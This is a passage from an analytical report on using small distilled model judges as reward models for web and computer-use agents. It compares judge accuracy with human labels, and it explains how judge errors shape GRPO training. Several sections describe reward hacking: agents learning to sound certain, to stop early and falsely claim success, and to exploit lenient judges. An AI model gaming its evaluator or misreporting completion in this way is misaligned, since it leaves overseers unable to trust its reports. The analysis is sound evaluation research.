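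The judges' errors aren't independent. If they were, a majority vote among three such judges would be right about 97% of the time, but in Sun and colleagues' tests, a vote among the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. Using models from different companies hardly helps, because judges from different model families agree almost as much as judges from the same one. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.709 for different families and 0.731 for the same family.

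Suppose, as a second example, that 5% of attempts fool all three judges, and that each judge also makes enough independent mistakes to lower its accuracy to 90%.

| Source of labels | Attempts kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 100% | 10% |
| Three judges, independent errors | 73% | 0.1% |
| Three judges, half of each judge's errors shared | 86% | 5.8% |

In the last row, the filter has removed almost all of the random errors and none of the shared ones. It still improves on a single judge, but by much less than in the second row. The high share of attempts that pass the filter doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because judges that make the same mistakes also agree more often.

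Even the strongest judges wrongly accept about twice as many attempts as they wrongly reject, so a wrong label that survives the filter is more likely to mark a failure as a success than the reverse. OS-Shepherd's second stage can't correct such a label, because its rewards depend on the same verdicts the teachers agreed on. If every teacher accepted an agent's false claim, the student is rewarded for accepting it too.

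Some of the variety among OS-Shepherd's teachers may also be less useful than it seems. In Sun and colleagues' tests, changing the selection of screenshots altered only 5 to 7% of verdicts, no more than repeating the same call did. Extra votes that differ only in their screenshots probably help against random errors but do little about shared errors.

Filtering also discards 15% of the attempts. These are the ambiguous ones, so the student gets little practice on the cases where a judge's skill matters most. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the attempts in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, so the correct verdict is often available even for ambiguous attempts, but a vote can't identify which judge gave it. Filtering the test set the same way would also remove the hardest cases and make the student look better than it is. Sun and colleagues avoided this by testing on human labels.

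### What would human labels cost?

People could decide the ambiguous cases and catch some of the errors that all the judges share. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours on 1,019 attempts, which gives a good idea of the work involved.

Their six annotators were computer science graduate students who had first tried the applications themselves. They read every screenshot, action and stated thought, and wrote down the reasons for their verdict. Three of them labeled each attempt, and all three agreed on 75% of the 1,128 attempts. Pairs of senior reviewers discussed the other 282, and the project dropped 109 attempts because of quality problems. A further review of 373 difficult attempts found 18 wrong labels.

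At the same rate, labeling OS-Shepherd's 70,000 attempts would take about 55,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work for one person. Labeling Yang and colleagues' 12,500 attempts would take about 9,800 hours, or about 3,300 if only one person labeled each attempt. Even labeling only the attempts that OS-Shepherd's filter discarded would take almost 10,000 hours.

Training data doesn't need the same care as a benchmark, so these figures are on the high side. But the 18 corrections suggest that a single quick reading would produce many errors on hard attempts. Xue and colleagues also had at least two people label each attempt and a third settle disagreements. Both groups used their human labels to test judges, not to train them. WebRL avoided the expense of human labeling by using rule-based checks.

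The definition of success also depends on the source of the labels. Sun and colleagues' annotators rejected even correct answers if the agent hadn't found or confirmed them on the pages it visited, and their judges follow the same rule. Yang and colleagues let their judge consider information missing from the screenshots if it is consistent with the screenshots and the agent's actions. An agent that correctly answers a question from memory would fail under the first rule and might pass under the second. So two distilled judges can disagree about an attempt even if both read it correctly.

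### What do OpenAI's terms allow?

Using a commercial model as the teacher also means accepting its provider's terms. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement for businesses and developers, OpenAI gives customers ownership of the output they receive but forbids them to use it to develop AI models that compete with its products and services.

The ban exempts models that are mainly meant to "categorize, classify, or organize data", if the customer doesn't distribute them or offer them commercially to others. Customers may also use output to fine-tune OpenAI's models through its own service. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which are undated but appear to be older, contain the same ban and exceptions.

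A judge that sorts attempts into successes and failures seems to count as a classifier, even if it writes out its reasoning first. The terms therefore seem to allow a laboratory to distill GPT-4.1 into a judge for internal use. It is less clear whether the laboratory may publish the judge, because the exception doesn't cover models that the customer distributes. Publication would still break the terms only if the judge competes with OpenAI's products, and it is debatable whether a small model for checking web agents does. This matters in practice because Yang and colleagues present their distilled judge as a way to make such training more accessible to other researchers.

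The agent may be a bigger problem than the judge. OpenAI also makes web agents, and Yang and colleagues compare their own agent's success rate with that of an OpenAI agent. A group that trains an agent on GPT-4.1's verdicts is arguably using OpenAI's output to develop a competing model, whether or not it also distills a judge. The exception for classifiers wouldn't apply to the agent.

These terms cover only OpenAI's output. WebJudge-7B also learned from Claude, and most of the reasoning in OS-Shepherd's training data came from Gemini, so the same question applies to both under Anthropic's and Google's terms, respectively. An open-weight teacher could avoid the problem if its license permits this use. Sun and colleagues found that the best open-weight judges were within 4 points of the most accurate proprietary one, so the loss in label quality might be small.

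## How much judging accuracy is lost?

A distilled judge repeats some of its teacher's mistakes and adds its own, but the combined loss of accuracy seems modest on ordinary attempts. The two OS-Shepherd models match human labels on about 86% of these, roughly 4 points less than the best large judge. On difficult attempts, where even the large judges are unreliable, the gap is 7 to 10 points.

The best-known figure for OpenWebRL-Judge-8B, 89.8%, measures something else: how often it agrees with GPT-4.1.

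### Agreement with the teacher

Yang and colleagues tested their judge on 500 attempts that they had kept out of its training data. The attempts came from different stages of the agent's training, and GPT-4.1 supplied the reference verdicts. The small judge gave the same verdict on 89.8% of them, or 449. Its F1 score, which combines precision and success recall into one number, was 92.1%:

F1 = 2 × precision × success recall / (precision + success recall)

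Both parts of the formula treat GPT-4.1's verdict as the truth.

On the same test, WebJudge-7B, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B all had lower accuracy and F1 scores than OpenWebRL-Judge, though some did well on precision or recall alone. This is weak evidence that they are worse judges, because the test measures agreement with GPT-4.1, and only OpenWebRL-Judge was trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts. If GPT-4o correctly rejected an attempt that GPT-4.1 had wrongly accepted, the test counted that as an error by GPT-4o.

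The two scores also don't show whether the small judge tends to accept failures or reject successes, which matters when it is used to train an agent. F1 equals 2A / (2A + D), where A is the number of attempts that both judges accept and D is the number on which they disagree. With D = 51, an F1 of 92.1% means that both accepted about 297 attempts and both rejected about 152. If the small judge accepted all 51 disputed attempts, it missed a quarter of the failures that GPT-4.1 caught, but if it rejected all 51, it missed none.

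Some published figures measure neither kind of agreement. ZJUSCL's *SeekJudge-9B*, another open judge for computer-using agents, has a "token accuracy" of 0.918, which is the share of words and word fragments it predicted correctly during training. Its training texts include analyses of single steps as well as verdicts on whole attempts, so the figure doesn't mean it judges 91.8% of attempts correctly.

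### From the teacher's verdicts to human ones

Suppose that GPT-4.1 matches human raters on 85% of attempts. (This figure is only an illustration.) The student disagrees with GPT-4.1 on 10.2%. Since there are only two possible verdicts, every disagreement either corrects a mistake by the teacher or spoils a correct verdict:

student's accuracy = teacher's accuracy + mistakes corrected − correct verdicts spoiled

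The result depends on where the disagreements fall.

| Where the student disagrees with its teacher | Student's agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Only where the teacher is wrong | 85 + 10.2 = 95.2% |
| Equally often where it is wrong and where it is right | 85 + 5.1 − 5.1 = 85% |
| Independently of whether the teacher is right | 0.85 × 89.8 + 0.15 × 10.2 ≈ 78% |
| Only where the teacher is right | 85 − 10.2 = 74.8% |

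The student agrees with the teacher on 89.8% of verdicts, so it could be as much as 10 points more accurate than the teacher or 10 points less. Both extremes are unlikely, because the student probably disagrees most often on attempts that are hard to judge, where the teacher also makes more mistakes. That would put the student's accuracy somewhat above 78%. But to match the teacher, the student would have to correct the teacher's mistakes as often as it introduces new ones, and nothing in its training rewards such corrections.

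There is little direct evidence on how accurate GPT-4.1 was as a judge in this project. Yang and colleagues read 100 failed attempts from their evaluation runs, where GPT-4.1 was apparently the judge. They attributed nine to unclear tasks or wrong verdicts, mostly unclear tasks. In the few wrong verdicts, the judge had marked a completed task as incomplete. Because they read only attempts that counted as failures, they could not have found any that were wrongly counted as successes.

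### WebJudge-7B against human labels

Xue and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human labels. Six web agents attempted the same 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and annotators labeled the results using the task, the actions and the screenshots. The table compares three versions of the judge. The last three columns are approximations derived from each agent's published success and agreement rates.

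| Who does the work | Agreement with people | Success recall | Fail recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at every step | 83.6% | 89% | 80% | 74% |
| o4-mini at every step | 85.7% | 77% | 91% | 85% |
| WebJudge-7B rates screenshots, a large model does the rest | 87.0% | 78% | 92% | 87% |

The last row is calculated as follows. On average, people accepted 39.2% of the attempts and the judge accepted 35.3%, so false rejections exceed false successes by 3.9 percentage points. Together they make up the 13.0% of attempts on which the judge and people disagree, which gives about 8.5% false rejections and 4.6% false successes.

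Giving the screenshots to a small model therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy. It may even have improved it, but WebJudge-7B's 1.3-point lead over o4-mini amounts to about 23 of 1,800 attempts, which is too few to be sure. WebJudge-7B's training screenshots came from three of the same six agents, but its lead over o4-mini is, if anything, larger on the other three.

However, a large model still gives the verdict in the setup that scored 87.0%. A small model that had to decide by itself might do much worse.

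An agreement figure alone doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In the table, GPT-4o and o4-mini are only 2 points apart in agreement, but the GPT-4o version overestimated the success rate of all six agents, while the o4-mini version underestimated it for all six. About a quarter of the attempts that GPT-4o accepted had really failed, compared with about 15% for o4-mini.

The judge's input affected its agreement with people more than the choice between these two models did. With o4-mini as the model in each case, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, compared with 79.5% for Pan and colleagues' design, which shows the judge only the last screenshot, and 78.7% for the judge from the WebVoyager paper. The WebVoyager judge sees every screenshot but also reads the agent's final answer, and Xue and colleagues found that false claims in those answers often led it to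 accept failed attempts.

### OSReward: small and large judges on the same human labels

OSReward provides the most direct comparison between complete small judges and large ones. Sun and colleagues tested 27 general models and their two OS-Shepherd models on 1,019 human-labeled attempts (440 successes and 579 failures). The attempts cover live websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, and some run to 100 steps. Every judge received the same prompt, the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots.

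OSReward-Hard is a subset of 284 attempts, most of which the human annotators at first disagreed about. Of these, 86 succeeded, so a judge that always answered "fail" would be right 69.7% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of success recall and fail recall, removes this advantage because any judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

All figures in the table are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy, hard cases | Balanced accuracy, hard cases |
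|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 88.2 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 88.9 | 59.2 | 68.1 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8 | 95.2 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 58.5 | 67.9 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
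| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 63.0 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 82.9 | 39.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (OS-Shepherd-9B before training) | 76.7 | 98.9 | 59.9 | 79.4 | 39.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 73.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Always "fail" | 56.8 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 69.7 | 50.0 |

On the full set, OS-Shepherd-9B is 3.6 points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.8 points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote most of the reasoning used to train it. The 35-billion-parameter version does no better. With 1,019 attempts, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the order of judges with similar scores is not reliable. The order at the top also depends on the settings, as GPT-5.5 reached 90.4% with its reasoning effort turned up further.

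Sun and colleagues describe 90% accuracy as a common working standard for a judge used in training, and only the best models come close to it. Training can still work with a less accurate judge, since WebRL's agent improved a great deal with one that was right about 80% of the time.

The best model judges are roughly as reliable as one careful graduate student on a first reading. Before the senior reviewers stepped in, any two annotators agreed on 83.3% of attempts. If their errors were independent, each was right about 91% of the time, because 0.91² + 0.09² is about 0.83. Shared errors would make the true figure lower. The final labels are more reliable than a single annotator or the best judges because several people worked on the difficult cases.

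The test also suits OS-Shepherd because some of its training attempts came from the same collection system and the same families of agents as the test attempts, and its training verdicts followed the same rules about what counts as success. The other models had to get these rules from the prompt. An automated comparison found no training task that closely resembled a test task, so OS-Shepherd can't simply have memorized the answers. But its 86% was measured on familiar kinds of data, and the figure combines web tasks with phone and desktop tasks.

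Grading the quality of a successful attempt is also harder than judging whether it succeeded. OSReward tests how well judges grade successful attempts for efficiency and unwanted side effects, on a measure where giving every attempt the same grade scores 50%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 63.5%. OS-Shepherd-35B scored 56.8%, and OS-Shepherd-9B scored 49.0%, which is no better than giving every attempt the same grade.

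### How well do small judges handle hard cases?

Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 198 of the 284 hard cases, as many as a judge that always answers "fail". This comparison somewhat understates Opus's ability, because it recognized about 70% of both the real successes and the real failures, while the constant judge would miss every success. Still, nearly a third of Opus's verdicts were wrong, and no other judge did better.

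Plain accuracy can be badly misleading here because most of the hard cases are failures, which favors strict judges. GPT-5.2 scored 63.0% and OS-Shepherd-35B 62.7%, but GPT-5.2 recognized only 30.2% of the successes, compared with 68.6% for OS-Shepherd-35B. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy was 53.8%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

OS-Shepherd also looks less impressive when measured by balanced accuracy. Sun and colleagues present their models as coming closest to the reliable judges at a fraction of the cost. On the hard cases, only five of the 27 general models beat the 35-billion-parameter version in plain accuracy, but seven beat it in balanced accuracy. One of the seven is Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap commercial model, which scores 65.2% to OS-Shepherd's 64.3%.

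Gemini 3 Flash's slightly higher average doesn't make it the better choice for training, because it caught only 44.4% of the hard failures, while OS-Shepherd-35B caught 60.1%. Gemini's average is higher because it accepts far more runs, both successful and failed. Which judge is preferable depends on how much more harmful a false success is than a false rejection.

Balanced accuracy also shows more clearly what OS-Shepherd's training achieved. On the hard cases, training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's plain accuracy by almost 21 points, from 39.4% to 60.2%, but its balanced accuracy by only 6. Fail recall rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, while success recall fell from 97.7% to 66.3%. Much of the improvement in plain accuracy therefore came from rejecting more often, and less of it from getting better at telling successes from failures. On the full set, balanced accuracy rose by 6.9 points,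 so the model did also get better at telling them apart.

### Why do judges accept failed attempts?

Nearly all the judges in OSReward lean toward accepting unfinished tasks. Sun and colleagues used a strong model to sort the wrong verdicts by type, and people then checked its labels. Accepting an unfinished task was every judge's most common mistake, making up two-thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors. The most extreme case was Qwen3-VL-30B, which caught 3 of the 198 hard failures.

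In one example, the agent recommended a documentary as recently popular, although the page dated it to 2017. In another, it opened the right Yahoo Finance statistics page for Nvidia but misread the value the user had asked for. Both attempts look finished, and the agent's closing messages sound as confident as after a real success, so a judge can catch the mistakes only by checking the messages against the screen.

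Sun and colleagues conclude that judges don't do this enough and rely mainly on the agent's own account. They tested it by removing parts of the input and running twelve of the judges again:

| Change to the input | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer or different screenshots | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
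| Reasoning and actions both removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

Varying the number of screenshots between one and 16 made little difference either. Each judge's accuracy moved by 2 or 3 points, with no trend. On web tasks, removing all the text lowered accuracy several times as much as it did on average, because the text includes what the agent typed into search boxes and forms, which may no longer be visible in the last five screenshots.

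This shows that the text matters a great deal, but it doesn't quite show that the text causes the leniency, because the list of actions is legitimate evidence and a judge should do worse without it. The experiment also doesn't show that judges ignore the screen, because they always had at least one screenshot. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing claim.

Other evidence points toward the same explanation, though. Among the hard cases, judges had the most trouble with failures in which the agent misread the screen. They did better with bad plans, which are visible in the text. The false acceptances that Xue and colleagues traced to agents' final answers also fit this explanation, and they come from different agents, tasks and judges.

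Judges are less accurate on long attempts. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with the benchmark's own rule-based checks. The judges' accuracy was 76% on shorter attempts and 57% on those with more than 16 steps, and the share of failures they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The last five screenshots often don't show enough to confirm that a long task is complete, so the judge has to accept more of it without evidence.

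Adding more of the latest screenshots doesn't seem to solve this. Choosing the relevant ones may work better. WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high even when OpenAI's Operator took 80 steps, while the two older designs got much worse on long attempts. WebJudge also differs from them in other ways, such as its list of requirements, so the choice of screenshots may not explain the whole difference.

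### Verdicts that change on a rerun

When a judge with partly random output evaluates the same attempts again, 6 to 9% of its verdicts change. This hardly affects its overall accuracy, because some verdicts change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of the models that Sun and colleagues tested this way.

Changes in verdicts between reruns mostly cancel out in a benchmark's average success rate, but not in reinforcement learning, where every verdict counts separately. If 9% of verdicts change on a rerun and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one verdict changes in a group of five attempts is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. If 6% change, the chance is about 27%.

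A judge that changes 6 to 9% of its verdicts when rerun agrees with itself only 91 to 94% of the time. If GPT-4.1 is about as inconsistent, OpenWebRL-Judge's 89.8% agreement with it is already almost as high as GPT-4.1's agreement with itself, and closer imitation would bring little. This is a guess, because GPT-4.1 wasn't among the models in this experiment and may have run with less randomness.

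Researchers can make a judge steadier by having it always choose the most likely next word, as OSReward's main test does. But when Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times with GPT-4o in this setting, the measured success rates still varied, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 points. A repeatable verdict can also be wrong. If a judge gives accepting and rejecting an attempt almost equal probability, fixing its output only hides that uncertainty.

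### Would newer models make better teachers?

All the teachers discussed here are older than the strongest models of December 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, the newest judge in OSReward, dates from May 2026, and GPT-4.1 is much older. There don't seem to be comparable tests yet of models released since.

Newer models have generally made better judges. Accuracy on OSReward rose from 81.0% with GPT-4o to 89.5% with GPT-5.5, and accuracy on the hard cases rose from 39.4% to 67.3%. But between those two models, overall accuracy fell from 87.4% with GPT-5 to 83.9% with GPT-5.2, then recovered to 87.1% with GPT-5.4. A newer model may also be stricter or more lenient than its predecessor, so anyone who changes teachers would need to check both recalls again.

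The 4-point gap between OS-Shepherd and the best large judge was measured in spring 2026 and may have grown since. In principle, researchers can update the student fairly simply by having a stronger teacher relabel the stored attempts and then retraining on the new labels. It is less clear that accuracy on new attempts will rise as fast, because agents have improved too, and a more capable agent's failures may be harder for any judge to spot.

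## What do a small reward model's errors do to the agent it trains?

How much a wrong verdict changes the agent depends on how the judge rated the other attempts at the same task. Some errors cancel out over thousands of attempts, but others add up because the agent learns to provoke them. In the most direct test with web agents, training on a distilled judge's verdicts worked about as well as training on GPT-4.1's, while an untrained judge of the same size made the agent much worse.

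### How a verdict becomes an update

Yang and colleagues train their agent with GRPO, the method that OS-Shepherd's second stage also uses. An attempt's advantage A is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token that the agent wrote in the attempt gets this same advantage, from the first click to the final answer. For each token, training then tries to increase

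min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated agent, divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.28. Raising a token's probability by more than 28% in an accepted attempt, or lowering it by more than 20% in a rejected one, therefore doesn't improve the training objective any further until the agent makes new attempts.

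If each reward is 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on how many attempts the judge accepts. For a group of five:

| Accepted attempts | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | Group dropped | Group dropped |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |

Suppose that all five attempts at a task failed. A correct judge returns five zeros, and the procedure drops the group. If the judge wrongly accepts one attempt, the group's whole update is an error. The error is also large, because the accepted attempt gets +2.0, whereas each real success gets only +0.5 on a task that the agent solves four times out of five. False successes therefore have the largest effect on tasks that the agent can't yet do, and false rejections on the easiest tasks, where one wrongly rejected attempt among five successes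 gets −2.0.

Such groups can be common. A judge with a fail recall of 85% and independent errors has a 56% chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of accepting at least one of five failures. With a fail recall of 60%, roughly what Sun and colleagues measured for an untrained Qwen3.5-9B, the chance is 92%. Yang and colleagues keep collecting attempts until they have 48 groups with mixed rewards, so each group that is mixed only because of a judging error takes the place of a useful one.

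The reward model's errors do more harm when attempts are long. Yang and colleagues add up the updates from all the steps of an attempt without dividing by the number of steps, because dividing would weaken the signal from harder tasks. A wrong verdict therefore changes the agent more on a long attempt than on a short one. Judges are also less accurate on long attempts.

### When most accepted attempts are failures

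If a judge has a success recall of 95% and a fail recall of 85%, and an agent succeeds on 10 of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 9.5 real successes and 13.5 failures on average. Its precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, is only 41%. When the agent succeeds half the time, the same judge's precision is 86%.

The harm from a precision of 41% depends on the training method. Some methods imitate the accepted attempts, so 59% of their examples would be failures. Yang and colleagues trained one agent this way and another with GRPO, both from the same starting point. The imitation agent's success rate in evaluation fell below 30%, while the GRPO agent's rose above 50%. False successes may not be the reason, since the imitation run also lacked the rule that drops uniform groups, and WebGym's agent improved while training only on successful attempts.

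GRPO compares attempts instead of copying the accepted ones. With the judge above, a real success earns 0.95 on average and a failure earns 0.15. Subtracting the group mean leaves only the gap between them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, call this gap J:

J = success recall + fail recall − 1

Here J is 0.80, so the signal is about 80% as strong as with a perfect judge, although dividing by the standard deviation changes this somewhat. The signal still favors real successes, even though most of the accepted attempts failed. J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so it is easy to calculate from the OSReward results. OS-Shepherd-9B has a J of 0.73 on the full set and 0.24 on the hard cases. The untrained Qwen3-VL-30B has a J of almost zero on the hard cases, so its verdicts there would give an agent almost no useful signal on average.

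*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out in theory how this gap affects GRPO and tests the result by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code. The model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative. The kind of error also mattered. According to Gupta and Joshi, with J at 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false successes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

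Some researchers therefore advise putting precision first when choosing a judge, and others advise maximizing J. Maximizing J seems better suited to GRPO, but only if the judge's errors are random.

### Random errors and errors the agent can learn

When a random error marks one attempt in a group of five failures as a success, each attempt has a one-in-five chance of getting +2.0 and otherwise gets −0.5, which averages to zero. Over many groups these updates mostly cancel, so they don't push the agent in any particular direction, but they waste computing time and make training less steady.

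Suppose the judge accepts any attempt whose final message sounds certain enough. If one of the five failed attempts ends with such a message, that attempt gets +2.0, and the same happens in later groups. The agent learns to sound certain. Once all five attempts in a group sound certain, the judge accepts them all and the procedure drops the group. The agent then keeps the habit because nothing in training discourages it.

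Most experiments that separate the two kinds of error use mathematics or code, where researchers can add errors to a reliable check. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Errors that a model can trigger are much more dangerous. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that the survey also covers, the check wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When the check instead accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger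 by chance and how much extra reward the trigger earned.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that this kind of training tolerates errors well. It argues that random reversals are a poor model of real checks, which usually make the same mistake every time, and that some "wrong" labels in earlier experiments were correct. When reference answers were taken from a model's own mistakes, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. Dropping uniform groups, as Yang and colleagues do, didn't help.

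An agent can probably learn to exploit some of a distilled judge's errors. The judge's most common mistake is probably accepting unfinished work that the agent describes as finished, which Sun and colleagues found in nearly every judge. To exploit this, an agent only has to stop early and report success, which weak agents often do anyway.

### GPT-4.1 against a distilled judge

Yang and colleagues trained two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter agent, one with GPT-4.1 as the judge and the other with OpenWebRL-Judge-8B. They evaluated both agents on WebVoyager (595 tasks), Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) and the shopping benchmark DeepShop (150 tasks).

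| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After GRPO with GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| After GRPO with the distilled 8B judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

Both judges clearly provided a useful signal, since each agent gained about 16 points over imitation. But the judges may not be equally good. The agents' averages are almost identical only because the one trained with the distilled judge scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop. That amounts to about 31 fewer tasks solved on WebVoyager and 7 more on DeepShop. If every task counts equally, the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as judge leads by 70.6% to 68.4%.

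Neither difference is firm evidence. With this many tasks, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of almost 5 points either way. The DeepShop gain is well within its own margin of error, and the WebVoyager loss is at the edge of its own.

Training also adds randomness, and Yang and colleagues report only one result per judge, with no repeated runs or error bars. In another project, described below, scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Other training choices also changed WebVoyager scores by as much as the judge did. For example, allowing 30 steps per attempt from the start, instead of beginning with 15, lowered the score by 7.4 points. The experiment rules out a large disadvantage for the distilled judge, but one of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

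The final scores also come from model judges: GPT-4o for WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini for Online-Mind2Web. Neither judge supplied the training rewards, which makes the scores more credible. But large judges tend to make the same mistakes, so an agent that had learned to exploit a shared weakness would score too high on all three benchmarks. Human labels on a sample of accepted attempts would show whether this happened, but Yang and colleagues report none. Their graphs of progress during training are weaker evidence than the final scores because the judge was GPT-4.1, which also supplied the rewards for one agent and the verdicts used to train the other agent's reward model.

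### What went wrong with the untrained judge?

In a third run, Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without training it for the task. The agent earned higher rewards than in the other two runs but did much worse in evaluation, a pattern they call reward hacking.

The low success rate in evaluation is a stronger sign than the higher rewards, because a lenient judge gives higher rewards even to an agent that hasn't changed. If the judge's errors had been random, the agent should have improved slowly or stayed the same. Yang and colleagues don't describe what the agent learned to do instead. It may have learned to stop early and claim success, since Qwen3-VL-30B, a larger model from the same family, accepted nearly all of the hard failures in OSReward.

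The distilled judge's advantage seems to come mostly from training on 12,500 examples of GPT-4.1's verdicts. Size doesn't explain it, because both judges have 8 billion parameters.

An agent trained with a large judge can also earn high rewards while its success rate falls. Yang and colleagues normally train for two passes over each batch of attempts. When they used three, the rewards stayed high, but success in evaluation peaked early and then declined. They attribute the decline to too much training on old attempts. Such training would magnify any errors in the verdicts, but it can also harm an agent when the verdicts are correct.

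### Comparisons with rule-based rewards

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, point out that OpenWebRL-Judge was compared only with other model judges. Matching GPT-4.1 doesn't show how much better an agent would do with correct rewards. They tested this in OSWorld, where each task has its own check. Their SeekJudge-9B is also a distilled judge, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash as teachers. Unlike the judges discussed so far, it turns the attempt into a written timeline, then generates questions about single screenshots for itself to answer.

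Two agents were trained on tasks in the Chrome browser, a presentation program and the operating system. The table shows average success on separate test tasks, measured by OSWorld's own checks. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are other model judges.

| Source of rewards | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
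| SeekJudge-9B | 28.0% | 31.6% |

Agents trained with SeekJudge scored 3.3 points higher on average than those trained with the checks (standard error about 1.2 points), even though the checks also decided the final scores. On the training tasks, however, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded more often with the checks (56.2%) than with SeekJudge (48.9%). With only 12 to 24 training tasks in each area, an agent may learn what those particular checks accept without getting better at new tasks.

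SeekJudge also has an advantage over a yes-or-no judge because it returns a graded score and rates every step, so five failures can still earn different rewards. In one area, Wan and colleagues tested it with only yes-or-no verdicts and still got 35.9% on the test tasks, compared with 30.4% for the checks. This single comparison on a small set of tasks suggests that a distilled judge can be good enough to replace the checks, but it is weak evidence that the judge is better.

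The choice of model judge mattered more for Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored about 5 points lower when trained with either CUAJudge or OS-Themis than with the checks. An agent trained with a mediocre judge can improve but still end up well short of what it could have learned.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges for training a 4-billion-parameter desktop agent. The paper's own judge also has 4 billion parameters and can send a second model to inspect the computer after an attempt, for example to see whether a file was saved. It was trained first on only those verdicts from another model that matched OSWorld's checks, and then by reinforcement learning against those checks. The agent's score is the share of 280 tasks it solved at least once in four tries.

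| Source of rewards | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 123 | 43.9% |
| ZeroGUI, which judges only from the recorded attempt | 127 | 45.4% |
| VeriCUA with an untrained judge | 128 | 45.7% |
| VeriCUA with the trained judge | 132 | 47.1% |

The rows are in the expected order, but only nine tasks separate the first from the last. The untrained judge did no visible harm here, unlike the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment. It could check the actual result instead of relying on the agent's account, which may have made it harder to fool. The training also included a penalty for moving too far from the starting agent, a penalty that Yang and colleagues left out.

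Judging single steps may be safer still. *PRO-CUA* (2026) compares ways of rewarding individual actions, using the same situations from successful attempts to train each agent. The starting agent succeeded on 27.5% of WebVoyager tasks. Training raised this to 34.7% with rule-based rewards, 36.6% with an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B as the judge and 36.8% with GPT-5-mini.

The two model judges differed in strictness, but according to *PRO-CUA*, GRPO's group comparison compensates for the difference. If one judge's scores are all lower by the same amount, or all half as large, the advantages don't change. This works less well for yes-or-no verdicts on whole attempts, because a stricter judge changes which attempts pass rather than lowering every score evenly. An agent that practices on fixed situations also has less opportunity to drift into behavior that fools the judge.

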